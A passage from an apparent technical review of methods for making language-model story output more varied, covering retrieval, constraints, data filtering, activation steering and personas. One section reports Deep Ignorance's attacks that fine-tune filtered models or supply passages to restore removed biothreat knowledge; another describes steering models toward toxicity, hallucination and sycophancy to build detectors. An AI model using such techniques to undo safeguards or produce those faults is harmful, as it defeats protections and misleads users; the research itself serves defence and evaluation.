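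Other tests also show that a varied collection can help, but that a model may not use its variety. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) found in a statistical comparison that models with retrieval produced significantly more diverse information than the same models did from memory. The paper warns that this advantage could vanish if the collections fill up with text written by language models. By contrast, Hu, Tandon and Arora (2026) report in *DIVERGE* that standard retrieval systems gave repetitive answers to open-ended questions even when the retrieved documents were diverse.

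One method for increasing diversity keeps a record of the viewpoints that earlier answers have covered. Before each new answer, the model names a missing viewpoint and writes a search query for it. The software ranks the results by relevance, with a penalty for documents that resemble those it has already used. The model then writes an answer from that viewpoint and revises it to make sure it still addresses the question. The method roughly doubled diversity compared with asking the model directly, with little loss in quality according to a model judge.

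Hu and colleagues searched the open web, so a small approved collection might run out of new viewpoints sooner. None of these tests involved writing stories, where the model may take only a fact or two from a passage and invent the plot itself.

### From 7 requirements to 39

The app's makers could also require certain content, such as a hedgehog hero, rain, and a lie that is later discovered. Each requirement rules out some stories, but it may also lead the model to write a different plot than it otherwise would have.

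*CS4* shows how well models cope as such requests accumulate. As the number of requirements rose from 7 to 39, the share that the model satisfied fell by about 35 percent for Llama 2 and about 20 percent for Gemma, both with seven billion parameters. The combined scores for coherence and satisfaction were:

| Model (seven billion parameters) | QUC(7) | QUC(39) | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
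| Mistral | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Llama 2 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| OLMo, base model | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| OLMo, supervised fine-tuning | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| OLMo, preference training added | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.34 |

Atmakuru and colleagues treat a small drop as a sign of creativity, but a model can also have a small drop because it performs badly from the start, as the OLMo base model does. A model that failed completely at every level would have no drop.

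The OLMo results are more informative. Preference training gave the model a lead of 0.16 with 7 requirements but only 0.04 with 39. Some of that smaller lead may come from ignoring the 500-word limit, since the preference-trained model's typical story had 843 words. The researchers argue that preference training helps a model choose among good stories it has already seen, which is less useful when few of those stories fit the request.

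The diversity scores mostly stayed level as requirements accumulated. Atmakuru and colleagues suggest that two effects cancel out, because a model has fewer relevant examples to imitate but more ways to combine the requirements. The experiment can't confirm this explanation because each model wrote only one story per prompt, so the scores don't show how different a second story from the same prompt would have been.

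Newer models satisfy far more requirements, though often superficially. In *UNSPECIFIC*, Sharma, Kaur and colleagues (2026) point out that a model can pass a test like CS4 by pasting the requirements into its text. When they took 39 requirements from a single news article, GPT-5 Mini met 89.7 percent of them. They then wrote more general requirements that fitted two similar articles, and made the easy ones harder. GPT-5 Mini met 78.2 percent of these, but only 46.5 percent still held in a summary a quarter of the article's length. Some of that loss is unavoidable, because a good summary omits details that a requirement may legitimately have asked for. Still, a summary would keep a lie that matters to a story's plot, but might drop one mentioned once in passing.

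An article written without access to the list met 50 to 60 percent of the shared requirements before the researchers made the easy ones harder. The number of requirements is therefore a poor guide to how tightly they restrict a model.

### Requirements that work together

Extra requirements can make a task easier. *How Creative Are Large Language Models in Generating Molecules?* asked models for molecules with a high drug-likeness score, a general measure of how much a molecule resembles existing drugs, and then added a second requirement. In the table, "success" is the share of outputs that met every requirement, and "new and different" is the share that also did not repeat a known molecule or another output.

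| Requirements | Llama 3 8B: success | Llama 3 8B: new and different | Llama 3.1 8B: success | Llama 3.1 8B: new and different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-like | 48.8% | 45.2% | 49.8% | 35.4% |
| Drug-like and easy to make | 56.8% | 38.4% | 63.4% | 30.6% |
| Drug-like and able to enter the brain | 50.8% | 50.4% | 57.4% | 42.4% |
| Drug-like and absorbed by the gut | 49.2% | 46.2% | 58.6% | 39.6% |

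Success rose when the prompt also asked for molecules that are easy to make, because these tend to share structures with drug-like molecules, so more of them are drug-like. Llama 3.1 produced drug-like molecules more often when the prompt asked only for molecules that are easy to make (55.2 percent) than when it asked for drug-likeness (49.8 percent).

The effect on variety depended on the requirement. Requiring molecules to be easy to make raised success the most, but produced so many repeats that the yield of new and different molecules fell. Requiring molecules to be able to enter the brain raised both success and yield. Results varied by about 5 percentage points between runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

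The pattern is clearer in a larger model. When the prompt asked only for drug-likeness, Llama 3 70B succeeded 94.6 percent of the time, but it repeated itself so much that only 13.4 percent of its outputs were successful, new and different. Adding the brain requirement barely changed the success rate, at 93.0 percent, but nearly doubled the share of outputs that met all three criteria, to 26.0 percent. A requirement can therefore increase variety when it moves a model away from a few answers it often repeats. In the story app, asking for rain and a lie might produce more variety than asking for a "good story", as long as the requirements change from night to night.

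Supplying examples had a stronger and more mixed effect. GPT-3.5 designed molecules that were predicted to bind to GSK3β, a human protein, only 3.2 percent of the time. Ten examples in the prompt raised this to 69.8 percent, but the share of valid molecules that were not repeats fell from 96.5 to 40.6 percent. The yield of successful, new and different molecules still rose, from 3.2 to 11.2 percent. The examples narrowed the model's search, much as a fixed set of papers did in the research-idea experiment, but the wider search had found very few useful molecules.

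### Training only on selected material

Selecting the training data seems to limit a model more strictly than retrieval does, because the model is trained on nothing else. But the model can still combine what it has learned into something its sources do not contain. It can also use new material from a user's prompt, and anyone with a copy of the model can train it further.

Chutaux trained an image generator on both texts and pictures, and it went beyond its sources by recombining them. The pictures were eighteenth-century European paintings, including portraits, landscapes and still lifes. The prompts were sentences from novels, essays and criticism of the same century, chosen to keep modern content out of the instructions. The output still moved towards abstract shapes and fields of color that don't resemble any painting in the collection.

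A collection from one period therefore did not keep the images in that period's style. It is less clear whether the abstract images count as creative, because Chutaux sorted them by eye without measuring novelty or quality, and a generator that has failed to learn its subject can also produce shapeless color.

Removing a subject from a large collection is easier to test than building a small collection from scratch. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological threats. Their stricter filter discarded any document that contained at least two terms from a list, which removed 8.42 percent of the documents from the main stage of training and 9.36 percent from a shorter final stage.

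The list flagged many harmless documents. In a milder version, a trained classifier checked the documents flagged in the final stage and classed nearly half as acceptable, which lowered the share removed there to 4.96 percent. The app's approved word list has the same weakness, since both lists screen text by its vocabulary.

The filtered models did much worse on questions about the removed subject, scoring no better than random guessing on one version of the test. They did as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. But these tests had fixed right answers, so they don't show whether removing documents made the models' writing less varied.

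O'Brien and colleagues also tried to undo the limit by training the filtered models on 305 million tokens of text about the removed subject. Scores on that subject stayed low through 10,000 training steps, whereas a few hundred steps or fewer are usually enough to undo safeguards added after pretraining. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not weaken the limit either, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's activations on unwanted subjects. The researchers acknowledge that a determined attacker could train for more than 10,000 steps. Each attack took about 17 hours on two processors, so the main obstacle may be finding enough good text on the missing subject.

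Supplying the information in the prompt was much easier, as the filtered models could answer correctly when given a passage that contained the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood both further training and a helpful passage. An app that combines a filtered model with retrieval therefore also depends on its approved collection to limit the model, because a single unsuitable document can resupply the information that the filter removed.

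Filtering also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing behavior. O'Brien and colleagues contrast their results with studies in which removing toxic text from training data sometimes made models easier to push into bad behavior. They suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness doesn't depend on precise knowledge. If that is right, the app's makers could keep a subject out of a model by removing the documents that explain it. Removing frightening books would probably not keep its stories gentle, because the model could still write about a fox eating a rabbit from what it had learned about foxes, rabbits and hunger.

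## Experiments on activation steering

Since neither a grammar nor filtered training data can reliably keep the app's stories gentle, its makers might turn to activation steering.

### Making and adding a steering vector

The most common recipe has five steps:

1. Collect pairs of contrasting examples, such as a gentle and a frightening version of the same scene.
2. Run the model on each example and record its activations at a chosen layer, often only those for the last token.
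3. Average the activations for the gentle examples, and do the same for the frightening ones.
4. Subtract the frightening average from the gentle one. The difference is the steering vector, v.
5. While the model writes a new story, add a multiple of v to the activations at that layer for each new token, and let the later layers carry on as usual.

In symbols, each activation h becomes h + λv, where λ is the steering strength. A negative λ pushes the story towards menace. (Researchers have also built vectors for character traits and for the assistant persona, which the next section covers.)

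Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show what λ does. Suppose the activations for two gentle examples are (2, 3) and (4, −1), which average (3, 1), and those for two frightening examples are (0, 2) and (2, 0), which average (1, 1). Then v is (2, 0). Suppose also that the model is partway through each of two stories, one about a dragon, with activation (1, 2), and one about a bear, with activation (1, −2). The next word in each is either "smiled" or "growled", and the first number in the activation is the logit for "smiled" minus the logit for "growled".

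| λ | Dragon story | Bear story | Cosine similarity | Probability of "smiled" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | (−1, 2) | (−1, −2) | −0.60 | 0.27 |
| 0 | (1, 2) | (1, −2) | −0.60 | 0.73 |
| 1 | (3, 2) | (3, −2) | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| 4 | (9, 2) | (9, −2) | 0.91 | 0.9999 |

A larger λ makes the gentle word more likely, but it also makes the two stories' activations point in nearly the same direction, because the steering vector added to both outweighs the differences between them. Language models usually rescale activations before each layer uses them, so direction matters more than length, and the later layers receive two very similar inputs. This is one way steering could make different stories more alike. At λ = 4, the activations are also far from those of any example, gentle or frightening, so the later layers may respond unpredictably.

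A single vector works best if the example pairs differ in similar directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measures this by the cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the average difference. In the toy example, the two pairs differ by (2, 1) and (2, −1), and each difference has a similarity of 0.89 with v. If a hungry fox and a thunderstorm are frightening in unrelated ways, the differences for their pairs will point in less similar directions, and the average may not work well for either.

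### Steering towards bad answers

Software that detects toxic or false answers needs examples to learn from, but well-trained models rarely produce such answers. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) tried to make examples by steering two Olmo 2 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, towards four faults: toxicity, hallucination, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and unfaithfulness (contradicting or going beyond a supplied document).

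They compared four ways of extracting a vector from 128 pairs of examples. One used the average difference described above, and another scaled that vector to length one. The other two trained a classifier to separate good from bad examples and took the vector from the classifier. They added each vector at every layer, at ten strengths from 0.1 to 1.0, and collected answers to 100 prompts at each strength.

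Stronger steering produced more of the intended fault but less coherent text. It also reduced diversity, measured by how much compression software could shrink the whole set of answers, since repetitive text compresses more. The correlation between λ and diversity was strongly negative in seven of the eight combinations of model and fault, and as low as −0.93. The exception was sycophancy in the smaller model, at +0.73. Variety of vocabulary within single answers fell much less.

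Each model gave only one answer per prompt, so the loss of diversity was between answers to different prompts. The experiment did not measure whether repeated answers to the same prompt also became more alike, which matters more to a child who asks for a dragon story every night. Compression also can't distinguish answers that share an idea from answers that each repeat their own phrases.

Steering can increase variety. *Want Better Synthetic Data?* (2026) used it to generate text in languages with little training data, and found that outputs generally became more diverse when the prompt contained no examples, particularly with smaller models. The gains were smaller and less consistent with examples in the prompt. A model that writes a language poorly may repeat itself, so steering it towards that language, or towards better text, could add variety. The effect of steering therefore depends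 on the direction and on how the model writes without it.

### Success, coherence and diversity together

Deshpande and colleagues then tested whether the steered answers were useful for training detectors. They compared detectors trained on steered answers from the smaller model with detectors trained on bad answers that the same model gave when prompted to misbehave. The detectors trained on steered answers did better in only 41 of 136 configurations. These were 29 of the 112 that steered every layer and 12 of the 24 that steered a single layer towards unfaithfulness.

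The table covers the 112 runs. Each score is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen bad answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Fault | Real examples | Prompted | Best steered | Steered runs that beat prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithfulness | 0.768 | 0.620 | 0.697 | 19 of 28 |
| Sycophancy | 0.944 | 0.739 | 0.781 | 8 of 28 |
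| Hallucination | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.991 | 2 of 28 |
| Toxicity | 0.926 | 0.836 | 0.814 | 0 of 28 |

The "best steered" column makes steering look better than it is, because it compares the best of 28 steered runs with a single prompted run. Even so, steering clearly helped with unfaithfulness, where most of the steered runs beat prompting.

More successful steering often produced worse training data. With the plain average-difference vector for unfaithfulness, the detector scored 0.693 at a strength of 0.4 but 0.569 at full strength, which was worse than prompting. A detector trained on garbled or near-identical examples may learn their quirks and miss ordinary faults. If the steering is too weak, the examples may not contain the fault at all. The useful settings lie between these extremes, and tuning for only one property can miss them.

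Deshpande and colleagues recommend choosing settings by the harmonic mean of success (S), coherence (C) and diversity (D), each rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

H = 3 / (1/S + 1/C + 1/D)

A low value for any of the three sharply lowers this score. Values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 average 0.63 but have a harmonic mean of 0.25, while three values of 0.6 have a harmonic mean of 0.6.

The evidence for this rule is moderate. Success alone correlated negatively with detector scores for both sycophancy (−0.41) and unfaithfulness (−0.57). The harmonic mean of all three properties, with diversity measured by n-grams, had correlations of 0.43 and 0.27, respectively. Coherence alone did better for unfaithfulness (0.60) but was misleading for sycophancy. In the single-layer runs, the three-part score had correlations of 0.62 to 0.65.

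The app's makers don't need to train a detector, but they also have to choose the steering strength, λ. A λ that makes every story gentle is useless if the stories are incoherent or all the same. They should also check how long the stories are. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one method of steering towards compassion lengthened responses from about 360 to about 1,000 tokens at high strengths, which would be a problem for a three-page story.

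### A different strength for each input

Developers usually find λ by trial and error, as *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) points out, and then use the same value for everything. But a story about a sleepy hedgehog needs less of a push than one about a wolf at the door. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, choose the strength separately for each layer and token:

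1. They record activations for examples that show the target behaviour and compress them to a smaller set of numbers that keeps about 40 percent of their variation.
2. They measure how far each example is from the centre of the group. The distance they use counts a step as larger if it goes in a direction in which the examples vary little.
3. They draw a boundary that contains 95 percent of the examples.
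4. During generation, they use the largest strength that keeps the activation inside this boundary. If no strength brings it inside, they use the one that brings it closest.

The method steers only at layers where the vector separates good examples from bad ones reasonably well. In the toy example, it would probably allow λ = 1, which puts the dragon story at (3, 2), among the gentle examples. It would rule out λ = 4, which puts the story at (9, 2).

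Vogels and colleagues tested the method on three open-ended writing tasks with six models. The figures below are averages over all tasks and models. The behaviour score is the share of unsuitable answers that steering corrected, and is negative if steering spoiled more answers than it fixed. MERA is an earlier method that sets the steering strength from a classifier's predicted error.

| How the strength is set | Behaviour score | Perplexity |
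|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1 | 0.32 | 4.3 |
| Fixed at 1.5 | 0.27 | 4.6 |
| MERA | 0.18 | 7.7 |
| In-distribution steering | 0.55 | 4.7 |

In-distribution steering changed behaviour far more than steering with a fixed strength did, and its text was only slightly less natural. Raising the fixed strength from 1 to 1.5 made both scores worse. MERA's high perplexity came mostly from one task, in which it steered too strongly and one model's answer became repetitions of the word "here".

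The study did not measure diversity. Keeping activations close to known gentle examples should prevent gibberish, but if those examples are all about bedtime and warm milk, the stories may stay close to those subjects too. *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (2026) also chooses a steering strength for each input, and its formula penalizes concentrating probability on a few tokens. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) weakens the steering when an activation already matches the desired behaviour, and switches it off for prompts unlike any of the contrasting examples. That would suit an app in which most stories are already gentle without steering.

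### Pushing parallel outputs apart

All these methods push every output in much the same direction. *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-Time Stiefel Activation Steering* (Zhu, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that generates several outputs at once and pushes them away from one another, without needing contrasting examples. At each token, the software collects the activations of all the unfinished outputs and adds a different vector to each. These vectors have equal length and are at right angles to one another. The set of all such groups of vectors is called a Stiefel manifold. The software chooses the vectors to increase the volume that the steered activations span. For two outputs, this volume is the area of the parallelogram formed by their two activation vectors, which is zero when they point the same way.

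Finding the best vectors at every token would take too long, so the software uses a one-step approximation. The approximation added 0.1 to 2 seconds per question in the tests.

The researchers first had small models write 20 tests for a computer program and measured how much of the program's code the tests ran. At a temperature of 1.0, coverage for Qwen3-1.7B rose from 60 to 91 percent of lines. Part of the gain came from fixing broken outputs, since the share of tests with valid syntax rose from 18 to 72 percent. With a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, coverage rose from 5 to 35 percent as the tests became more varied, but the share with valid syntax fell from 90 to 80 percent.

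The gains were smaller when models proposed scientific ideas. A model judge scored Qwen2.5-3B out of 10 for fluency, which reflects the number and variety of ideas. At a temperature of 0.2, steering raised the score from 2.68 to 5.09. But at a temperature of 1.0, the model scored 5.42 without steering and only 5.81 with it. A developer who wants more varied ideas should therefore try a higher temperature first.

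This method could help the app offer a child four different stories to choose from. It would not make tonight's story differ from last night's, because it separates only outputs generated at the same time.

### Turning up creativity

If a direction in a model's activations corresponds to creativity, developers could steer the model towards it. In *CreativityNeuro*, Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026) compared activation steering with a method that changes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Their method runs the model on short creative prompts, such as "Surprise me", and on plain ones, such as "Be precise". It scores each weight by multiplying the weight's size by the size of the activations that pass through it. It then selects the weights that rank near the top for creative prompts but not for plain ones, and multiplies them by a number greater than one.

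The researchers tested six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on the divergent association task, which involves naming ten unrelated nouns. The edited models scored at the 94.1st percentile of human test-takers on average, and the steered models at the 93.9th. Models given creative examples in the prompt reached the 87.9th. These results are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked each model's best settings using scores on the same test.

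They then kept those settings for two new tasks, a stronger test. The models listed unusual uses for common objects and designed challenges for a game show, and 720 people rated the results. On unusual uses, the weight edits raised originality by an average of 0.36 standard deviations and surprise by 0.43. On the game-show task, they raised originality by 0.40 and overall creativity by 0.24. Activation steering produced no reliable gains on either task.

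The comparison may be unfair to activation steering. Its vector came from the difference between high-scoring and low-scoring lists of nouns, so it may have captured how to write a good list and little else. On the noun task, a vector built from the same short prompts as the weight edits did no better than prompting, so a better vector would have to come from other data, such as stories that people had rated.

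Both methods made the outputs more varied. For unusual uses, activation steering reduced the average similarity between a model's answers by 6.6 percent, compared with 2.4 percent for the weight edits. On the game-show task, activation steering reduced it by 3.0 percent and the weight edits by 5.5 percent. Although activation steering increased diversity more on the unusual-uses task, people did not find its ideas there reliably more original.

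The weight edits also made the suggested uses less useful. One highly rated answer proposed hollowing out a book to make a giant marimba. More original uses already tended to be less useful before editing (correlation −0.49), so the edits mostly moved the models along an existing trade-off between originality and usefulness.

### Creativity and hallucination

Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, examined whether the parts of a model that help it invent stories also lead it to invent facts. They used two models, one with seven billion parameters and one with eight billion, and counted a wrong answer to a short factual question as a hallucination.

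In one experiment, they switched off small components of each model one at a time by replacing each component's output with its average value. They identified the ten components whose loss most reduced creativity on two story-writing tasks. Switching off several of these raised the models' accuracy on factual questions well beyond the range for 200 randomly chosen components. With one component off, for example, a model correctly placed the solar system's largest volcano on Mars instead of Venus. The models' fluency barely changed.

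The Llama components that Glazer and colleagues used as examples were in layers 11 to 16 of 32. Schapiro and colleagues found that editing only the last half of the layers was enough, on average, to get the full gain on the noun task. Both findings point to middle and late layers, whereas Banerjee and colleagues explained layer contrasting as suppressing early layers that contribute to unusual ideas.

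Glazer and colleagues also built a creativity vector. For each of 50 sets of three words, they had the models write one story from a plain prompt and another from a prompt that asked for an unconventional story and ruled out the obvious plot. They then steered the models in both directions along the vector and measured their accuracy on trivia questions and the surprise in their stories, defined as the average change in meaning from one sentence to the next.

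| Steering strength | Accuracy, one model | Surprise, same model | Accuracy, other model | Surprise, same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (away from creativity) | 54.2% | 0.039 | 50.0% | 0.058 |
| 0 | 50.2% | 0.051 | 45.0% | 0.079 |
| +2 (towards creativity) | 44.0% | 0.057 | 33.8% | 0.083 |

Accuracy rose when steering in one direction and fell in the other, so the effect can't simply be damage from adding a vector. But the trade-off was poor both ways. In the second model, steering towards creativity lowered accuracy by 11 points and raised surprise by only 5 percent, while steering away raised accuracy by 5 points and lowered surprise by 27 percent. Some settings made both measures worse. At +1.5, the first model was less accurate than without steering, and its stories were slightly less surprising.

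The effect also appeared in tasks other than stories. Steering towards creativity raised Llama's score for unusual uses from 19.3 to 28.6, and steering towards factual accuracy lowered Qwen's score on the noun task from 68.1 to 60.7.

A possible explanation is that the vector partly represents avoiding the obvious, because the creative prompts used to build it told the models to avoid the obvious plot. Avoiding the obvious helps with stories but hurts with trivia, where the obvious answer is often right.

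### What similar directions do not prove

Glazer and colleagues also built a hallucination vector from the difference between wrong and right answers. Its cosine similarity with the creativity vector was 0.74 in Qwen and 0.69 in Llama, which they take as evidence of a shared mechanism. For contrast, they used a vector for film-review sentiment, which should be unrelated. But in Qwen, that vector had a similarity of −0.46 with the creativity vector and −0.39 with the hallucination vector. The 0.74 is less striking given that supposedly unrelated vectors can also have similarities this far from zero.

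Low cosine similarity can mislead too. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), two directions each detected the same property almost perfectly, but their cosine similarity was only 0.11, and neither was close to the direction that changed the model's behaviour. Cosine similarity compares two lists of numbers, but it doesn't show what the later layers do with them or whether changing one trait will change the other.

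*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) tested features meant to represent separate concepts and found that steering one concept also significantly changed others. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) describes a stricter test of two directions that affect how a model uses supplied text. The researchers added one direction while continuously removing the other from the activations, and the added direction kept its effect in three of four cases.

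The same approach could test whether developers can suppress hallucination without suppressing creativity. If both vectors have length one and a cosine similarity of 0.74, a step against hallucination is also 0.74 of a step against creativity. Subtracting 0.74 times the creativity vector from the hallucination vector leaves a vector perpendicular to creativity and about two-thirds as long as the original. Steering against this new vector might reduce false answers without affecting stories, or it might do nothing if the removed part caused the false answers.

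Schapiro and colleagues found that their creativity edits lowered scores on a general-knowledge test by 3.1 points. They tried to separate creativity from knowledge by excluding any weight that was also important for knowledge questions. This roughly halved the number of edited weights, but scores fell by a further 0.7 points. They caution that the failure may reflect how they ranked weights rather than a basic limit of the models.

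Until someone finds a way to steer creativity and hallucination separately, developers should expect steering against hallucination to make stories less inventive, and steering towards creativity to introduce errors. This doesn't apply to every way of reducing errors, since chain of verification slightly increased variety in the story test described in the previous section. But the tradeoff in steering suggests that the app should not use the same setting to write the plot and check facts. It could write the plot without pushing the model towards factual accuracy, then check the story's claims about hedgehogs in a separate call.

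## Experiments on persona conditioning

Activation steering requires access to a model's internals, which commercial chat services rarely provide. Developers can set up a persona such as the app's tortoise with the prompt alone.

Developers can train a persona into a model. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes character training, in which developers show a model examples of how a character should and shouldn't behave. The assistant that post-training produces is also a persona. Developers with access to a model's activations can also steer it towards a character's traits. These methods are soft constraints, and their effect on variety depends largely on whether an app uses one persona or many.

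### One persona or many

Suppose a model without a persona sets 85 percent of its stories in a forest and 5 percent each at sea, in a city and in space. When it answers as a retired sailor, it sets 91 percent at sea and 3 percent in each of the other places. When it answers as a forester, a bus driver or an astronaut, it sets 91 percent in the forest, the city or space, respectively.

| Prompts | Entropy (bits) | Effective number of settings |
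|---|---|---|
| No persona | 0.85 | 1.8 |
| The sailor every time | 0.58 | 1.5 |
| Four different personas in equal shares | 2.00 | 4.0 |
| Four sailors in equal shares | 0.58 | 1.5 |

The total entropy has two parts:

entropy of all stories = average entropy within a persona + information that the persona gives about the story

With four different personas, these parts are 0.58 and 1.42 bits. With four sailors, the second part is zero, because knowing which sailor told the story doesn't help predict its setting. A persona can therefore reduce variety within every session that uses it and still increase variety across the whole collection, provided that other personas lead to different settings.

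### Ordinary people and fitness founders

*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) compares people's ideas for fitness products with GPT-4o's. Each of 99 people proposed ten ideas, one at a time. GPT-4o did the same in 99 separate sessions without a persona, 99 with "creative" personas and 99 with "ordinary" ones. The creative personas were named figures from the fitness business, such as the founder of Lululemon. The ordinary ones were drawn at random from a public collection, and included a museum curator and a small business owner in Memphis who distrusted IT services.

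The researchers sorted each idea by its fitness goal, the psychological need it met and the form of the product. A portable dumbbell set for use on vacation, for example, fell under strength, convenience and traditional equipment. There were 28 categories and 810 possible combinations.

| Source of ideas | Categories | Combinations | Categories in ten first ideas | New categories per further idea |
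|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 28 | 208 | 14.3 | 1.02 |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 23 | 89 | 8.7 | 1.02 |
| GPT-4o, creative personas | 27 | 164 | 12.3 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary personas | 27 | 208 | 14.1 | 0.88 |

First ideas show how far apart sessions start. People start far apart because each person knows different things, which Deng and colleagues call knowledge partitioning. Training a model merges the writing of millions of people into one distribution, and every session without a persona starts from that distribution. The last column reflects fixation, the tendency of early ideas to limit later ones. GPT-4o without a persona was no more fixated than people were, so its lack of variety came from its sessions starting close together.

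On this account, a persona directs a session to a particular region of the model's knowledge rather than giving the model that person's talent. Texts often mention well-known founders together, so their names lead to neighbouring regions, while a curator and a software engineer lead to distant ones. However, the creative personas all came from one industry and the ordinary ones came from many, so the result may show only that mixed backgrounds work better than similar ones. Inventive chefs, architects and choreographers might have done as well as the ordinary people.

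The advantage of ordinary personas over creative ones is also smaller in newer models. With GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary personas covered 198 combinations and creative personas covered 172. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 215 and 196. Without any persona, GPT-5.6 Sol covered only 68 combinations and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 63, both fewer than GPT-4o, so there was more room for either kind of persona to increase coverage.

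Ordinary personas made GPT-4o more fixated, as the last column shows. To counter this, the researchers had the model write ten short titles, revise them to be bolder and more distinct, and expand them into full ideas. With ordinary personas, this produced 240 combinations from 83 sessions, compared with 196 from 83 people. The gain was smaller when the model wrote its ideas one at a time, as the people had. People who followed a similar procedure covered 184 combinations, so it did not help them. The study did not rate usefulness, and some of the extra combinations may be products nobody would buy.

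The categories ignore wording, so the rise from 89 to 208 combinations reflects different products, even if personas also change the model's style. Embeddings can't show this because they mix style with ideas. The embedding similarity was 0.71 between a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, but only 0.37 between two people's suggestions to eat more fruit. GPT-4o assigned the final categories, which might have biased them, but a Gemini model agreed with 77 percent of its labels and ranked the conditions in nearly the same order.

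### Choosing a set of personas

Azad and Baten tried a more systematic mixture. They wrote 32 personality profiles, one for every combination of high and low on the "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion and openness. They tested three models on three tasks and compared the diversity of the outputs with that of people using a ratio ρ, where 1 means as varied as people. The mixture raised ρ in eight of nine cases, with no clear change for GPT-5.4 on the alternate uses task. For advertising slogans, ρ rose from 0.18 to about 0.93 with GPT-5.4 and from 0.67 to 0.96 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. These scores came from embeddings, so some of the gain may reflect a change in tone, such as an anxious slogan next to a cheerful one.

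Random or systematic mixtures may still contain personas that lead to similar answers. *Breaking Homogeneity* describes four ways to choose a set of five personas. All four use an embedding model to measure how different the persona descriptions are.

| Method | Source of personas | What it aims for | Distance between closest pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice, for comparison | Existing pool | Nothing in particular | 13.7 |
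| Coverage | Existing pool | Five that are close to most of the pool | 10.5 |
| Dispersion | Existing pool | The largest distance between the closest pair | 21.0 |
| Uniform-coverage sampling | Pool plus new personas | Equal attention to every region, then coverage | 7.9 |
| Evolution | Pool plus new personas | Isolated personas, then dispersion | 24.4 |

The evolutionary method starts with the most isolated personas in the pool. A language model rewrites them, using written feedback on how far each one is from the others. The software keeps valid new personas that are isolated enough, removes near-duplicates and repeats the process. The method uses no information about the task, so an app could reuse the same set for many kinds of request.

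The researchers tested the sets on the alternate uses task with a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model. Diversity here is how large a region of embedding space the answers cover, and originality is their average distance from common uses.

| Prompt | Diversity | Originality | Usefulness | Valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 1.42 | 10.79 | 4.30 | 98.4% |
| Random personas | 1.54 | 11.89 | 4.28 | 99.3% |
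| Evolutionary personas | 2.53 | 13.61 | 4.08 | 98.5% |
| Prompt designed for creativity | about 5.2 | 17.15 | about 3.4 | 96.8% |
| That prompt with evolutionary personas | 6.11 | 17.65 | 3.38 | 97.9% |

Compared with the task alone, evolutionary personas raised diversity by 78.8 percent and originality by 26.1 percent. Random personas raised them by only about 9 and 10 percent, so the choice of personas mattered more than having some. The prompt designed for creativity had a much larger effect than any set of personas, but it reduced usefulness more. Personas are a mild way to add variety, which may suit an app whose stories also have to make sense to a five-year-old.

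The formal guarantees in this work cover only the personas. Coverage and dispersion provably find the best set of personas by their own measures, while evolution has no such proof. Nothing guarantees that distant personas will give distant answers. Across 14 configurations, the correlation between the spread of the personas and the spread of the answers was 0.40 on the alternate uses task (90 percent interval from −0.19 to 0.78) and 0.55 on open-ended questions. However, dispersion beat coverage in all 12 matched comparisons.

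A widely spread set of personas also differs from the population it came from. The set chosen for coverage lay close to 90 percent of the personas in the original pool, while the evolutionary set lay close to 0.2 percent. Developers therefore need different personas depending on whether they want to hear from typical users or get unusual ideas.

Diverse answers also don't show that a model portrays people accurately. If it gives every sailor a parrot and every grandmother a knitting basket, the stories score well on diversity even though each repeats a stereotype. Research on simulated students gives some reason to doubt the accuracy of personas. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase et al., 2026) cites a study in which teachers found that such students all used complex language and showed little emotional response. It also cites evidence that models do well on tasks even when told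 to act as struggling students. A persona may be a useful source of variety without being evidence of what such a person would think. For the story app, personas based on jobs and hobbies seem safer than ones based on nationality.

The app could use a varied set of personas and still keep its narrator. A sailor or a baker could propose the plot in one call, and the tortoise could tell the story in the next.

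### How long a prompted persona lasts

A model playing a character, such as a tortoise talking to a child, may drift out of character as the conversation goes on. Leins and colleagues measured this drift in 1,200 conversations between a simulated student with ADHD and a friend asking about the school day. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open-weight models played the student. Each conversation had 28 turns, half of them the student's. After every four turns, four models that had not seen the persona rated the student's symptoms on a clinical scale from 0 to 54.

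The researchers compared several ways to restore the persona. The software inserted each message for one reply only, either on a fixed schedule or whenever the score had moved far enough from its starting value.

| Message to the model | Timing | First score | Last score | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two-sentence reminder | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
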